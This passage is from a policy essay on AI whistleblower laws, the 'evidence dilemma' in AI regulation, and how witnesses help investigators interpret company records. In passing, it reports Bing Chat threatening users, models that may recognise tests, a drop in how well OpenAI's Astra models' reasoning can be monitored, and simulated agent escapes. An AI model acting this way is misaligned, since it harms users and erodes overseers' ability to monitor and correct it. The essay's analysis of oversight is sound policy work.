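| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with power over the employee or the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or similar people in the company |

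The first row is important because, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out, SB 53 defines a "covered employee" by responsibilities, so an engineer who comes across an alarming log while doing unrelated work may have no protection under it. The federal bill has no such limit. It would also protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, which the Institute for Law & AI considers its most important feature.

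AIWI and CARMA (2026), two non-profits that study whistleblowing and AI risk, want Congress to remove the bill's phrase about failing to respond appropriately, which they call undefined. The phrase might require an employee to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, but a junior engineer may know only about the danger.

The US House version of the bill protects "any lawful act" of providing information. Talking to a Senate investigator would normally qualify, but copying a thousand files onto a personal drive might not, and judges would have to decide. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance*, a 2008 discrimination case, a federal appeals court held that whether the employee is protected depends on factors such as how she got the documents, whom she gave them to, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking her employer's rules. An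 engineer who has just found evidence in a log could hardly work out whether the law would protect her for copying it.

Neither measure lists newspapers or outside evaluators among the people an employee can tell. SB 53 probably covered someone in Korbak's job, but METR is a non-profit, not a government authority. He also denies disclosing anything improperly, which makes it awkward for him to claim protection for a disclosure. If officials want evaluators to interpret records for them, the law should protect employees who talk to those evaluators.

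### Evidence about a harm that has not happened

Better whistleblower laws would only reveal records of past events, but the people who warn about AI mostly fear something that has never happened. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models, partly because he wanted rules to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

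Casper and colleagues argue that demands like these have a bad history. They quote three calls for more evidence without saying who made them. A doctor made one to Congress in 1965 about tobacco, a sceptic of climate action made another in 1990, and the third is from Lofgren's letter. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but someone who sincerely doubts a danger asks for evidence in the same words as someone who is stalling. The historical examples also come from disputes in which the danger turned out to be real, and people have also demanded proof of dangers that turned out to be imaginary.

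Their better argument is that the available evidence is a biased sample, because companies choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Some harms are also hard to measure, so researchers study them less. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. A vehicle with a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight would still have a 39 per cent chance of surviving nine flights.

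Casper and colleagues therefore divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a ban, but that it is a reason to pass process rules now, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures. In February 2025 the United States had only one of them fully in place, a national institute for AI safety. Newsom signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

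Process rules would also counter an incentive to leave dangers out of written records. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who email their supervisors when they notice a design flaw, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. A law requiring written risk assessments would make companies create a record anyway. But staff who write for a regulator choose their words carefully. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring were probably more candid than they would have been on an official form, and requiring more forms may not lead staff to send more emails like theirs.

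### The case for demanding proof

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI, since there is no past data to check the estimate against. If they are right, a government that acts on such estimates could justify almost anything, because someone can always produce a high one. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that lawmakers should write new rules only once they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. This test is reasonable, even though his firm invests in AI companies. Anthropic applied much the same test to Amazon's jailbreak when it showed that smaller models could find the same flaws.

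Early fears about AI have been wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that would now seem weak, because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm because OpenAI had imposed it on itself and could end it at will, but a statute is harder to undo. The June order against Anthropic also showed how much a government can do on thin evidence.

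The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues criticised the industry ties of seventeen researchers, but those researchers asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues, in turn, accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. Both camps could support a duty to report incidents, but they would still disagree about a halt to training, which is a highly committal policy.

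Process rules also do not stop anything by themselves. Someone who expects a catastrophe within two years will not be satisfied with a reporting system that takes three years to produce useful data. For that person, even weak evidence may be enough to justify acting despite the downsides, while for Casado the same evidence would fall far short.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the research by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI can improve quickly and unexpectedly, so governments often have to decide before they have good evidence. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared and make some harms impossible to prevent.

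Agreeing on the response before the evidence arrives can ease the dilemma. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued for such "if-then commitments" during the debate over SB 1047. A government or company might decide, for example, that if a model can replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, nobody may release it until determined attackers reliably fail to get that advice from it. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on the rule, and if it never exists, the rule requires little more than testing. Agreeing beforehand also saves time. If legislators start only once a model has that ability, and take two years as Congress did over phone records, developers will have released several more models by then.

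The approach depends on noticing that a model has crossed the line, which is harder if the model can recognise a test. It also depends on someone enforcing the commitment. Transformer favoured making companies adopt and keep such commitments, without writing the details into law. In February 2026, OpenAI released a model without the safeguards that its own framework prescribed, which suggests that purely voluntary commitments are not enough.

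Another response is to count more things as evidence. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues include historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great harm. But physicists can predict the explosion because they have a well-tested theory of how the weapon works. No comparable theory predicts what a more capable AI model will do, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the science of modern AI is immature. A simulation of AI agents escaping is therefore better evidence than a guess, but much weaker evidence than a prediction based on physics.

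History can inform decisions about AI risk, but the lesson depends on which precedent is chosen. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread out of his control and reached between 5 and 10 per cent of the computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had been warning about such weaknesses for years. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and Bommasani and colleagues blame policymakers for dealing with incidents one at a time instead of making the network safer. Officials who read only the log of the latest AI incident could make the same mistake. But someone who wants to reassure them can cite a different precedent, such as recombinant DNA, where the feared disaster did not happen.

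A company's internal forecasts describe the future, but they are also checkable records of what the company expected. From the late 1970s, Exxon's own scientists projected how much burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, and Geoffrey Supran and colleagues later found that most of those projections were accurate. An AI developer's internal forecast of what its next model will be able to do would also be valuable as a record of the company's expectations, though the forecast itself might be wrong. The company would find it hard to publicly dismiss a danger as science fiction if its own planners had estimated when it would arrive.

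### What a witness can add

In June 1973 John Dean, a former White House lawyer, told a Senate committee that President Nixon had helped cover up the Watergate burglary. It was Dean's word against the president's. Three weeks later another former aide, Alexander Butterfield, told the committee that Nixon recorded conversations in his office. Butterfield brought no tape and accused nobody, but investigators now knew what to demand. Nixon first refused and then offered edited transcripts. The Supreme Court ordered him to hand over the tapes in July 1974, and he resigned just over two weeks later.

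The Watergate tapes settled the dispute, but investigators knew to ask for them only because Butterfield had revealed that they existed. Investigators also needed witnesses to investigate an 18½-minute gap in one recording. Nixon's secretary testified that she might have erased part of it by accident, and technical experts concluded that someone had erased it in several separate steps. Nobody could have learned either of these things from a transcript.

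The letter from the three dismissed OpenAI researchers contains no documents, but an investigator could use it in much the same way. Korbak mentions working on finding the root cause of a drop in "monitorability" in the company's Astra models. People monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, so a drop means they can learn less this way. A committee could infer that OpenAI measured the drop and that someone investigated it, and could ask for the measurements and any findings. Balesni writes that he discussed industry-wide commitments on the subject with board members and top executives, so there may also be minutes or emails about those discussions.

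Committees also need witnesses to explain what a record means. The record of the 27 June alarm does not settle whether OpenAI's staff were wrong to let the test continue, because that depends partly on how many alarms the monitoring tool had raised that month. Their decision looks reckless if there had been three, but is easier to understand if there had been three thousand, nearly all of them harmless. In the second case, the company's real mistake may have been to rely on an alarm that people had learned to ignore. Someone who was on call that month could tell a committee how many alarms there were and where to find the figures.

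A witness can be mistaken, may have seen only one team's work, and may hold a grudge against a former employer. Officials should therefore treat her assessment of the danger as one person's view and check her claims about the files. This also suits the witness, because naming a document to a Senate investigator is legally much safer than copying it, though she may still lose her job. By his account, Korbak shared nothing confidential, and OpenAI dismissed him for the way he talked to METR.
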